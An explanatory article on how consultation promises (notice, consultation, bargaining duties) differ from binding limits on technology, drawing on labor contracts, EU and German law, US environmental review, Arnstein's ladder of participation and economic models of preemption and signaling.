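# Consultation promises in place of binding limits on technology

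## What is a consultation promise, and how does it differ from a binding limit?

A consultation promise is a commitment to inform, hear or meet people before or after a decision that affects them. The party that makes the promise keeps the power to decide. A binding limit is an enforceable rule that forbids a use of technology or sets conditions on it, and the deployer cannot waive it alone. People who ask for a limit often get a consultation promise instead. For example, a union that wants to keep automated machinery out of a port gets advance notice of its arrival, and residents who oppose a highway get a public hearing. Consultation promises appear in union contracts, environmental law, corporate outreach and the safety policies of AI companies. People disagree about whether they change what gets built or mainly weaken the demand for a limit.

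Much of the difference lies in wording, so it helps to compare different clauses about the same technology. In an invented example, a call center plans to install software that listens to every call, scores the employee's tone and sends the score to supervisors, who will use it in discipline. The employees' union has a collective agreement with the company. Michigan State University's *Glossary of Collective Bargaining Terms* defines such an agreement as "a written legal contract between an employer and a union." The agreement fixes pay, hours and other conditions, and a US employer may not modify its terms without the union's consent, as the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector bargaining law, explains in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*.

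If the union believes the company has broken the agreement, it files a grievance. If the two sides cannot settle it, many agreements require arbitration, in which a neutral outsider rules. AFSCME, a public employees' union, lists the arbitrator's authority to issue final and binding decisions among the points a contract should cover.

### Seven versions of one clause

The mildest consultation promise is notice, as in "The Company will inform the Union 60 days before it introduces call scoring." If the union objects, the company still decides. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) sorted technology clauses from past and current US contracts and found that notice was the most common right unions had won over the introduction of new tools. Marriott hotel workers, for instance, negotiated 165 days' notice.

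A consultation clause requires the employer to discuss a change with the union but leaves the decision to the employer, as in "The Company will meet the Union before it introduces call scoring and will answer its objections with reasons." The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) defines consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue between the employer and employees' representatives. The representatives can give an opinion and obtain a reasoned response to it. If a decision is likely to change the organization of work substantially, the two sides must talk "with a view to reaching an agreement," but the employer does not have to reach one.

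With a duty to bargain, the company would promise to "negotiate in good faith over call scoring, and not introduce it before agreement or impasse." At impasse, meaning a genuine deadlock, the company may put its last offer to the union into effect, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. The union can dispute that the deadlock was real, and if the Board agrees, the employer has to return to the table. The Board once ordered a company to grant a clause on automatic deduction of union dues, after finding that the company had refused to bargain over the issue solely to frustrate an agreement. Reviewing that order in *H. K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board may require negotiation but may not compel either side to accept a contract term. An employer may also change the scope and direction of its business without bargaining over the change,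 and then has to negotiate with the union only about the effects on employees.

A substantive standard concerns the tool itself: "The Company may use call scoring only if its error rate is below 3 percent for speakers of every accent, and only if a supervisor listens to the call before any discipline." The company chooses whether to deploy the tool, but an arbitrator decides whether it meets the standard, so the company does not judge its own compliance.

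The parties can also refer the dispute to an arbitrator: "If the parties do not agree within 90 days, an arbitrator will decide whether, and on what terms, the Company may introduce call scoring." German law has a similar rule. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, in the translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice, gives works councils a say over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Works councils are elected employee bodies with legal rights in the workplace. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides by majority vote, and its decision replaces an agreement. The labor court appoints the committee's chair if the two sides cannot agree on one, and the chair votes only after a tie.

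A consent right might say, "The Company will not introduce call scoring without the Union's written agreement." The union decides, so the company can't introduce the software if the two sides fail to agree. Kresge found contracts that required the union's advance approval for the final decision on new technology.

The last kind of clause is a ban, such as "The Company will not use automated scoring of employees' calls during the term of this agreement." The two sides can then disagree only about what the words cover, and an arbitrator settles that. A ban can cover less than it seems to. USMX's *Master Contract* for 2024 to 2030, between port employers on the US East and Gulf Coasts and the International Longshoremen's Association, bars employers from developing fully automated terminals. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction," so the ban doesn't apply to a terminal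 where people still control some of the machinery. The same article allows remotely operated gantry cranes in the container yard, as long as a union operator controls the movement of the cargo.

These clauses differ less in how much talking they require than in their fallback rule, which determines what happens when talks end without agreement. A duty to bargain may lead to months of meetings and still end with the employer's last offer, while a consent right can keep the software out without any meetings. Union lawyers draft with this in mind. In *Protecting Worker Privacy*, a memo with model clauses on workplace surveillance, the machinists' union (IAM) calls prohibition a goal for every contract. It advises negotiators who cannot get prohibition to fight for notice, limits on what surveillance can be used for, and a duty to "meet and confer" about where the cameras go.

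### Process or substance, enforceable or voluntary

These clauses and their equivalents outside the workplace differ in two ways. A process commitment is a promise about how someone will make a decision, while a substantive standard is a test that the decision itself must pass. Either kind can be voluntary, or it can be enforceable, meaning that someone other than its author can compel compliance or impose a penalty.

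| | Enforceable | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Process** | Employers covered by the EU directive must consult employees' representatives on major changes in work organization; courts or agencies can enforce the duty. | A technology company surveys its users before a launch and publishes the answers. |
| **Substance** | Port employers bound by the USMX contract may not develop fully automated terminals before it expires on September 30, 2030. | An AI company pledges to pause development under stated conditions. It can repeal the pledge, as Anthropic did with the pause commitment in its safety framework. |

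An employer cannot delete a legal duty to consult, whereas a company can delete its own pledge to pause, even though the pledge sounds stronger than a right to a meeting. The European Union obliges its member states to enforce the duty through administrative or judicial procedures and sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive." If a court may hold up a deployment until the employer has consulted, the delay gives employees bargaining power. However, each member state chooses whether to apply the duty to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20, and may excuse an employer where disclosure or consultation would seriously harm the business.

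Enforceability also varies. A terminal operator that introduces technology in violation of the USMX contract owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a full year, which a large operator might treat as a cost of doing business. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor, which is harder for any operator to budget for.

The consent right has features of both categories in the table. It is a process rule because it sets who must agree, but it counts as a binding limit because it bars deployment until they do. The same words in a company's own policy, with nobody able to enforce them, would be a voluntary promise.

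Three institutions outside labor relations combine these elements differently. One is the environmental impact assessment, a study of a planned project's likely effects, and usually of alternatives to it, done before officials approve the project. Under US federal law, the resulting report is called an environmental impact statement. A court can reject an inadequate statement, but an agency that has properly studied the harm may still approve the project.

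Stakeholder engagement means a company's efforts to hear from users, neighbors, workers or advocacy groups through surveys, advisory boards or public meetings. Where no law or contract governs these efforts, the company chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. It typically combines procedures (tests for dangerous capabilities, reports, internal review) with substantive requirements, such as safeguards the company must have in place once a model crosses a threshold.

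### When a commitment changes the decision

A commitment is a real constraint if the decision made under it (*d₁*) differs from the decision the same party would have made without it (*d₀*). The commitment's position in the table does not settle whether it has this effect. Only *d₁* ever happens, so anyone who wants to know *d₀* has to estimate it, for example from earlier plans or from similar companies that made no such promise.

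This makes some real constraints easy to miss. Suppose the managers of the call center also wanted webcam monitoring, but dropped it before sending the first notice because they knew they would have to defend the package to the union. The minutes of the consultation would record no concession. A researcher who counted amendments during the talks would score the clause at zero, even though it kept webcams off several hundred desks.

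The opposite error is just as easy to make. Managers who never wanted webcams can include them in the opening proposal so they can give them up later, and the minutes will record a victory for the union.

Timing matters for the same reason. Dhaliwal (2021) called a port union's contract language insufficient even though it guaranteed prior notice of automation and a joint committee on its effects. Terminal operators decide to invest in automation several years before a project starts, and the equipment already exists by the time the union receives notice under the clause. An operator can comply fully with such a clause with *d₁* equal to *d₀*. The American dockworkers' contract reverses the order by requiring employers to complete the whole procedure before they buy the equipment. That procedure consists of up to 120 days of local negotiation, then 30 days for a joint committee, then binding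 arbitration.

Holding a meeting also doesn't show that consultation had any effect. Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, described a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials presented a grant proposal under Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods. When residents demanded to know why they had had no part in drafting it, officials called for a show of hands for and against each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favors motherhood. The city could document a large attendance and a vote, but neither affected what the proposal contained.

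In Denver, by contrast, consultation without a veto did change a plan. Planners in the same federal program assumed that residents who bought from high-priced local stores needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the storekeepers, though they overcharged, also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare or salary check. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This is unusually good evidence that consultation constrained the planners, because they had stated their plan before they listened to the residents.

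### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities at the US housing department, and her article remains the standard reference on token participation. She took participation to mean redistributing power to people who had been excluded from politics and the economy. She ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder by how far citizens could determine the outcome.

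On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or to "cure" the participants. Arnstein counted neither as participation. The next three rungs are degrees of tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow from officials to citizens. Consultation, the fourth rung, invites opinions through surveys, neighborhood meetings and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will heed them. Placation gives citizens some seats or an advisory role, but officials keep the right to judge the advice. Citizens first gain real power at the sixth rung, partnership, where the two sides negotiate and neither can change the ground rules alone. The top two rungs are delegated power and citizen control.

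Arnstein called consultation a legitimate step toward full participation, but a sham when officials offer nothing beyond it. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and all but one of those did so because citizens angrily demanded it. In Philadelphia, community leaders threatened to protest against the city's grant application, then rewrote its section on participation. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their organization (including funds for its own staff), and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until they and the city had negotiated their differences.

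She acknowledged that the model was a simplification, "designed to be provocative," and that real programs might need 150 rungs. Neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and she left out obstacles such as racism among officials and the difficulty citizens face in organizing a representative group.

Writers on AI have adopted the ladder. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users on the informing or consultation rungs at best under ordinary AI practice. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle when they come without enforceable rights of influence. In the call center example, the notice clause would sit on the third rung, the consultation clause on the fourth, and the consent right among the rungs of real power. The error-rate standard and the ban have no rung because the ladder ranks who decides, not what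 they may decide, and a legislature could ban call scoring without consulting any employees.

Other critics object to ranking participation by power at all. Collins and Ison (2006), in *Dare we jump off Arnstein's ladder?*, drew on research into water management in Europe, where farmers, towns and agencies often disagree about what the problem is. They argue that people work out what the problem is by participating, and that a ladder measuring only the transfer of power leaves out this learning. They also cite Tritter and McCallum's work on British health care, which noted that some patients do not want to be involved, or want different kinds of involvement on different issues. It therefore makes little sense to call every arrangement short of citizen control a failure.

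The Denver case supports the objection. Consultation worked there because the planners were wrong about how residents lived, and the residents could correct them. Consultation helps less when both sides understand the technology but want opposite things. A call center employee, for example, may know exactly how the scoring works and still be unable to stop it.

For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members about electronic monitoring and automated management. Among members who strongly agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs, 72 percent also reported meaningful input into how their workplace used technology, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. The survey cannot show whether the understanding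 or the influence came first. About a quarter of all respondents said that they understood the tools but had no meaningful say over technology at work.

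## How can consultation change a decision when the decider keeps the last word?

A company that has to consult its employees can hear every objection and still do what it planned. Sometimes it changes the plan anyway, because the employees told its managers something useful or because refusing would have caused more trouble than giving way. Over several years, a duty to consult can also change which specialists an organization employs and whose advice its leaders hear. Research on these effects, much of it about European works councils and US federal agencies, points to six mechanisms. Each can fail even when the decider follows the procedure exactly.

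### New information

In Denver, residents changed the planners' minds because they knew something the planners did not. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) worked out when such knowledge is worth the time it takes to collect. They compared consultation to a huddle in American football. A team needs a touchdown and has 30 seconds left. If the players huddle, they learn facts about each other and may think of a better play, but they have time for only one attempt. Suppose they could make two attempts without the huddle, each with a 29 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.71² = 0.496, so huddling is slightly better if it gives the single attempt a 50 percent chance. The huddle wastes time if the players already know the same things, or if what they don't know is irrelevant to the play.

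Managers at large companies with works councils gave Freeman examples of useful consultations. One company told its council how much it had to save to keep an engineering facility open, and left the employees to find the savings. Schemes that managers had thought infeasible turned out to work.

Both sides in that case wanted to keep the facility. When they want different things, employees have a reason to exaggerate and managers to discount what they hear. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem. One party knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message affects them only through that decision, and the listener cannot check it. The paper shows that the informed party will report only a range within which the fact lies. The listener learns less as the two sides' interests diverge,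 and past a certain point learns nothing.

Suppose, for example, that the harm from call scoring lies between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the employees know the figure. Managers want to spend an amount on safeguards equal to the harm, while employees want them to spend 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount it wants. If managers took exact reports at face value, employees would add 10 to the true figure, so managers stop believing exact reports. At most two messages remain credible, "below 30" and "above 30." Managers respond by spending the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for the first message and 65 for the second. When the harm is exactly 30, employees want 40, which is equally far from both responses. They do better with the first message when the harm is below 30 and with the second when it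 is above 30, so they have no reason to lie.

If employees wanted only 2 more than managers did, the two sides could sustain five such grades. If employees wanted 25 more, managers would learn nothing from them and would spend 50 whatever the employees said. This is a problem for people who want a limit on a technology, who usually want one because their interests are far from the deployer's.

The result applies only to claims that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models of "verifiable disclosure," in which people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Employees who bring recordings of misscored calls do not need the managers' trust. A right to test the software may therefore help them more than a right to comment on it. Likewise, Freeman and Lazear argue that employees will doubt a manager who claims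 that the firm is in trouble, unless their council can inspect the books.

Employees may also keep quiet because the company could use what they say against them. If they reveal a faster way to work, the company may raise their quotas. Freeman and Lazear conclude that employees share more when they have some control over how the company uses the information. In the 1920s, employers in the United States set up their own councils, which at their peak covered about 10 percent of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transportation and public utilities. These councils had the right to be consulted but no access to company financial records. Some managers complained that workers did not truly cooperate, while workers complained that they had no real power. Most of the firms abandoned their councils within the next decade.

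Even accurate and credible information may not matter to the decider. In a paper on environmental impact assessment, Ortolano and Shepard (1995) argued that agency power, corporate power and interest-group politics often do more than scientific studies to determine which projects go ahead. Similarly, a company that already knows its software misjudges some accents, and doesn't mind, won't learn anything from a meeting about the problem.

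### The cost of delay

Nearly every manager in Freeman's interviews said lost time was a major drawback of consultation. This loss of time gives employees influence even over managers who learn nothing from them.

Suppose that each month of waiting costs the call center company $2 million, and that the union can ask a court to halt the rollout because the company did not consult properly. (French judges have ordered such halts.) If the court would stop the rollout for three months with probability 0.4, the expected cost is

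0.4 × 3 months × $2 million = $2.4 million.

Suppose a union's lawsuit would have a 0.4 probability of costing a company $6 million. A company that cares only about the average outcome will accept changes costing up to $2.4 million if the union agrees not to sue. If the probability is 0.05, that limit falls to $0.3 million. The union can therefore win eight times as much in the first case, even if the contract and the meetings are identical.

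Courts and legislatures can weaken a right to consultation by making a halt less likely, without changing the duty to consult. The main procedural statute in US environmental law is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental impact statements. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and lawmakers of both parties all took steps to curtail NEPA in 2025.

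The union gains leverage only from a delay that it can lengthen or shorten. A fixed 60-day notice period might cost the company $4 million, but the company loses that money whether or not it makes concessions, so the union cannot offer a shorter delay in exchange for them.

The company will also look for cheaper ways to reduce the risk. If $500,000 of legal work on the consultation file would cut the probability of a halt from 0.4 to 0.05, it would save $2.1 million in expected delay costs and leave the union bargaining over the remaining $0.3 million. Legal Planet's *NEPA as a veto point* (2025), a post on a blog by environmental law scholars, describes both responses among US agencies. Some "bullet proof" their reports against lawsuits. Others seek the agreement of every group that might plausibly sue, which is likely to moderate the policy. Opponents who reject a project outright may sue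 despite either response.

A more basic flaw in the calculation is that it leaves out harm. The union's leverage depends on how much money the company would lose by waiting. Suppose call scoring would do $10 million of harm to employees, and safeguards costing $3 million would prevent it. The company refuses the safeguards because it stands to lose only $2.4 million from delay. Suppose the company also plans to install harmless software that routes calls to whoever is free, and each month without it would cost $20 million. With the same court and the same odds, the union could extract up to $24 million in concessions over the harmless software.

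In an example from Legal Planet, a rule that slowed the Forest Service down could protect forests when the main environmental concern was clearcutting, especially in old-growth forests. The same rule can harm forests that need active management to reduce the risk of fire. *The Procedural Hangover*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank critical of NEPA litigation, argues that lawsuits have also obstructed low-carbon power and long-distance transmission lines.

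*Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, proposes letting sponsors continue permitted work while an agency corrects its analysis, provided they first post a bond large enough to repair any environmental harm the new analysis identifies. The sponsor's costs would then depend on the damage rather than the delay. Opponents would lose most of their bargaining power, including in cases where money cannot repair what is lost.

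### A record that someone can use later

Consultation produces documents that can later be used against the decider. Suppose a call center's managers answer the union's objections in writing and state that the software is equally accurate for all accents. A year later, the company disciplines an employee over a call that the software misread, and the union shows the statement to an arbitrator. Managers who foresee this have a reason to test the software before they make the claim, and the results may change their minds about using it.

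US administrative law relies heavily on such records. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast write that in formal rulemaking an agency must hold a hearing similar to a trial, set out substantial evidence for its decision and explain why it rejected alternative findings. They add that courts readily overturn a decision if the agency had clearly made up its mind before weighing the evidence.

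How much a consultation record constrains the decider depends on what a reviewer will ask. If an arbitrator asks only whether a meeting took place, the company needs only an attendance sheet. If the arbitrator asks whether the company answered the objections, the company needs reasons that stand up to questioning. If no outsider will ever review the file, managers can write what they like in it.

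A strict reviewer can make the record worse, though. Karkkainen writes in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that agencies fear lawsuits over missing information, so they often substitute quantity for quality and produce large, costly documents that inform nobody.

Consultation can also come too late to change a decision. US federal agencies must prepare privacy impact assessments when they develop or buy systems that handle personal information. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that agencies do not always start these assessments early enough to affect their decisions. An agency that starts its assessment after buying a system is likely to use it to defend the purchase. EPIC (2024), a privacy advocacy group, told the White House budget office that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies had in many cases failed to complete required assessments at all.

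### Alerting outside allies

A union that cannot stop a rollout itself may know someone who can, such as a regulator, a legislator or the company's largest customer, and advance notice gives the union time to reach them.

In a 1987 article, *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that politicians write procedures for agencies largely to keep control of policy. Legislators have little time to watch what agencies do. If the law forces an agency to announce its plans and hear comments, the groups that stand to lose will watch the agency and complain to their representatives. Political scientists call this a "fire alarm," in contrast to a "police patrol." It leaves politicians with less enforcement to do because constituents and the courts take on some of it, according to a passage from the article quoted in Wikisum's study notes, *McCubbins,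 Noll, and Weingast*.

In their 1989 article, McCubbins and colleagues explained why elected politicians need warning before an agency acts. A simplified version of their model places pollution rules on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants a 3, the Senate a 5 and the president a 7, and they pass a law that aims for 5. The agency then issues a rule at 6. The House and Senate would like to return to 5, but the president prefers 6 and vetoes their bill. The agency can choose anything between 3 and 7, because at least one of the three will always block a reversal. Once the rule is in force, it also gains supporters outside government. A slow and public procedure gives all three a chance to intervene while the old rule still stands.

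The port union that Dhaliwal studied got its notice so late that any ally would have had to undo an investment instead of preventing one. Confidentiality can also keep workers' representatives from seeking outside help with a plan. European companies give works councils some information in confidence, as Freeman and Lazear note, and council members may not repeat it to outsiders.

An ally also needs the power and the will to act. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm deters an agency only if its overseers can credibly threaten to punish it or undo its decision. Legal Planet's *NEPA as a political tool* (2025) lists further conditions for environmental disclosure to work through politics: the press and civil society have to spread the information, the public has to care enough to mobilize, and officials have to respond. Political polarization makes officials less likely to respond,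 because they may dismiss pressure that seems to come from the other side. The post finds little systematic evidence on how often disclosure changes a project in this way.

The people who design a procedure also can't be sure who will benefit from it. McCubbins and colleagues expected legislators to "stack the deck" by designing procedures that favor the groups a law is supposed to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays to physicians. When the agency invited comments on its plans, it responded more to physicians who expected cuts than to those the reform was supposed to help. A company that consults on call scoring may likewise hear most from the software's vendor.

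### Changes made in anticipation

Managers who expect objections can change their plans before the first meeting, as in the webcam example. US environmental law reveals some of these changes, because agencies must write a full impact statement only for projects with significant effects, and they have strong reasons to keep projects below that threshold.

NEPA regulations required agencies to consider measures that would reduce the damage from a project, but not to carry them out. Agencies often adopt them anyway. If an agency modifies a project until its effects are no longer significant, it can issue a "mitigated finding of no significant impact" and skip the full environmental impact statement. Courts have accepted these findings, and *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* credits them with encouraging mitigation in "a somewhat backhanded way." A procedural rule has thus led agencies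 to change their projects, at least in their written plans.

An agency that reasons this way will pay for just enough mitigation to get below the threshold, as long as that costs less than the full review. Rawlins (2007), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, argues that the practice has weakened the protection NEPA offers. A full statement would have required the agency to identify and consider less harmful alternatives. Agencies can also avoid review by doing less, which is a loss if the project they abandon would have thinned a forest to prevent fires.

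Something similar could happen at the call center if the contract required consultation only over tools that supervisors use in discipline. To avoid consultation, the company might stop using the scores in discipline, which would be a real constraint. Or it might rename them "coaching scores" and let supervisors look at them informally before deciding whom to discipline. The appeal of each option to the company depends on how the contract defines discipline and whether the union can challenge the label.

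Whether a company changes its plans in advance also depends on how likely its managers think a court order is. In the delay example, managers who had never heard of a court halting a rollout might put the probability near zero and change nothing. A single well-publicized court order could change plans at many companies that never go to court.

### Specialist staff

Requiring an organization to study a problem could influence its decisions by changing whom it hires. A US agency that builds dams might employ mostly civil engineers. If the law requires it to study how its dams affect fish, it will have to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will raise that concern in internal discussions. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) uses this example to explain how environmental review could influence an agency that has no sympathy for the review's purpose.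 It draws on Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), which found this dynamic at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service.

This mechanism differs from the other five because it does not require outsiders to win a dispute. The scientists are present while engineers are still sketching the dam, long before a public hearing. They can also use outside pressure. A biologist who warns that a court will reject the report gives the project manager a reason to move the dam, even if the manager doesn't care about fish. Without the threat of a lawsuit, the biologist has to rely on persuasion.

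Specialists on an agency's staff do not necessarily make its decisions. Stern and colleagues (2010) compared how different groups of Forest Service staff understood NEPA. Members of the teams that do most of the daily review work put more emphasis than other staff on minimizing environmental and social harm. Line officers, who typically make the final decision, put the most emphasis on efficiency and the least on minimizing harm.

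The organization's incentives may explain part of that gap. According to Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), law professor Eric Biber argued that agencies systematically neglect hard-to-measure goals when they conflict with more measurable ones. A dam's budget and completion date are easy to check, while the health of a fish population is much harder to establish and may take years to change.

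Specialists can also lack the authority to make colleagues cooperate. GAO found that federal privacy offices did not know about all of their agencies' systems containing personal information and could not hold other staff accountable for preparing the required assessments.

Shapiro (2017), in *Structure and Process*, interviewed 32 people who had worked on cost-benefit analyses or environmental impact assessments for US agencies. Analysts who were independent of the program staff found it easier to challenge the decision their agency preferred. However, agencies brought them in later, when there was less left to decide, and their separation may have limited their long-term effect on the agency's culture. The analysts still clearly preferred to be independent.

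## How can a consultation promise weaken the demand for a binding limit?

A company that expects a strict law can sometimes avoid it by adopting a weaker voluntary measure first, which political economists call preemption. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett quote Herbert Phillips of the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998). Phillips thought that the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government." A consultation promise might preempt a law more cheaply than other voluntary measures, since the company only has to hold meetings.

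Legal scholars have made a similar charge against companies that pledge to look after employees, customers and communities. Lucian Bebchuk and his coauthors warned that such pledges would "raise illusory hopes that could deflect pressures" for protective laws (quoted in Kovvali, 2023, *Stark choices for corporate reform*). The charge is hard to prove, because a voluntary measure that stops a campaign for a law may still give the campaigners more than they could have expected to win.

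### When the voluntary measure is worth something

Maxwell and colleagues modeled a contest between polluting firms and consumers in three stages. First, the firms choose how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. Next, consumers see the cuts and decide whether to enter politics. Entering is costly because they have to learn how the pollution affects them, find one another and agree on a strategy. If they enter, both sides lobby, and the government may require further cuts. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. The firms can foresee how consumers will respond, so they cut pollution voluntarily only if that costs them less than the political fight.

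A simplified example shows how this works, with fixed odds in place of the lobbying contest. Suppose a legal limit on call scoring is worth 100 to the employees of a call center and would cost the company 100. A campaign for the limit would cost the employees 20 and succeed with probability 0.3, and the company would spend 10 opposing it. If the company does nothing beforehand, the employees expect to gain

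0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10,

and the company expects to lose 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40.

Now suppose the company first installs safeguards that are worth *v* to the employees and cost it the same amount. A successful campaign would add only the remaining 100 − *v*. The employees stop campaigning once

0.3 × (100 − *v*) ≤ 20, or *v* ≥ 33.3.

The company therefore spends 33.3 and avoids an expected loss of 40. The employees receive 33.3 instead of an expected 10. Both sides do better because they avoid the losses a fight would cause.

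Maxwell and colleagues derive this result more generally. Voluntary cuts make consumers "soft," because further cuts are worth less to them, and firms "tough," because further cuts cost more. If both sides lobby anyway, the government requires less than it would have without the voluntary cuts, but the total reduction is larger. Lobbying would therefore leave consumers better off than if firms had made no voluntary cuts, so consumers who choose not to lobby must be better off too. The proof assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works.

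The size of the voluntary measure depends on how much it costs to campaign:

| Cost of the campaign | The company's best choice | Employees' expected gain | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Offer nothing and fight | 25 | 40 |
| 20 | Install safeguards worth 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 35 | Offer nothing, since no campaign will come | 0 | 0 |

Employees who cannot afford to campaign get nothing, because the company has no reason to offer them safeguards. Employees also do worse when campaigning costs very little. At a cost of 5, the company would have to offer safeguards worth at least 83.3 to keep them from campaigning, and it would rather risk a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues similarly argue that if public funding for consumer groups makes political action too easy, firms may give up voluntary cuts, leaving both sides worse off.

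Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release US law did not restrict at the time. Total releases fell by 40 percent from 1987 to 1992. States with more members of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, had lower releases per dollar of manufacturing shipments. The estimate accounts for differences in income and population, and for the possibility that pollution affects who joins. Maxwell and colleagues treat membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, although it could also reflect other local differences, such as plant managers who care more about pollution.

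A legal duty to disclose may have contributed to the fall. From 1987, federal law made manufacturers report their releases of more than 400 chemicals, many of them otherwise unregulated. Firms that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out, and those with the largest losses later cut their releases more than others in their industry. The law was purely a process commitment, since a factory could report its releases and go on polluting. Yet it gave environmental groups information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves, which made it easier to campaign for limits. Nobody can say how much of the fall the law caused, because there are no comparable figures for earlier years.

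In the model, the favorable result for consumers also depends on firms being unable to reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because they have built cleaner technology into the plant or sold an environmental group the right to dictate how they log a forest. Many consultation promises would not satisfy this condition. A company that promises to meet its employees has not installed any safeguards, and it can stop meeting them once the campaign is over unless a contract or a law holds it to the promise.

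### Boycotts and other pressure on companies

Many campaigners have also turned to pressing companies directly because they regard federal legislation as slow or even impossible, as Dana and Nadler (2019) note in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. This complicates any accusation that a corporate pledge preempted a law, because a group that accepts the pledge and stops lobbying for a bill may have already concluded that the bill would fail.

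*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bard Harstad, includes this kind of pressure in a model with a firm, an activist and a regulator. The firm can adopt permanent rules for itself at any time, the regulator can impose rules on the firm, and the activist can start or end a boycott. A boycott is then a war of attrition, in which both sides lose more the longer it lasts and each hopes the other will give in first.

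Egorov and Harstad explain in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018) that who gives in depends on how much competition the firm faces. If customers can easily buy a similar product elsewhere, the activist can recruit them to a boycott with little effort, and the firm may never get them back. Such a firm tends to concede quickly, and may regulate itself before any boycott begins. A firm with few competitors can wait, so the issue is more likely to end up with the regulator.

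In 1995, Shell planned, with government support, to sink the Brent Spar, an obsolete oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace organized a boycott and won, after sales at Shell's German gas stations fell by 40 percent at one point. Groups in several countries boycotted Nestlé for more than a decade over its marketing of infant formula, but had little success until regulators in many places stepped in. Egorov and Harstad attribute the difference to competition, since drivers could fill up at another station while Nestlé dominated its market. These cases illustrate their model, but two are too few to test it.

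Shell's case also shows why self-regulation does not always replace a law. No government was about to forbid the sinking, so the boycott produced a restraint that public politics would not have. An activist who calls off a boycott in exchange for talks is in a weaker position. The company has not committed to anything permanent, and if the talks fail, the activist has to start the boycott again, perhaps after the press and customers have lost interest. A pause of fixed length can also delay pressure, much as Hollywood's four-year contracts postpone the next strike.

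### When the promise is worth nothing

Suppose the call center company offers no safeguards and only promises to hear the employees' views. If the promise has no value and everyone knows it, the campaign is still worth 10, so the employees should go ahead. An empty promise can stop them only if it changes something else in the calculation.

It could change the odds. Legislators who hear that the company is consulting its workforce may conclude that somebody is handling the matter and turn to another bill. If the probability of success falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the campaign is worth

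0.15 × 100 − 20 = −5,

and the employees drop it. Any probability below 0.2 would have been enough. The company has avoided an expected loss of 40 for the price of a few meetings, and the employees have lost the 10 they could have expected from campaigning. They don't have to be fooled for this to happen. They can know exactly what the promise is worth and still give up, because the legislators were the ones it reassured.

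The promise could also make the campaign more expensive. A union has a limited number of people who understand the software, and they cannot brief legislators while they are preparing for meetings with the company. If doing both raised the cost of the campaign from 20 to 31, the campaign's net value would be −1.

Or the employees could overestimate what the promise will bring. If they believe that consultation will produce safeguards worth 34, they stop campaigning, just as they would if the company had installed those safeguards. By the time they learn they were wrong, the company may have bought the software and the bill may have failed.

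All three effects can instead strengthen the demand for a binding limit. If the company's answers in consultation give the union documents that raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, the campaign is worth 20, twice as much as before. The arithmetic shows how small a change can stop a campaign, but not how often a promise causes such a change.

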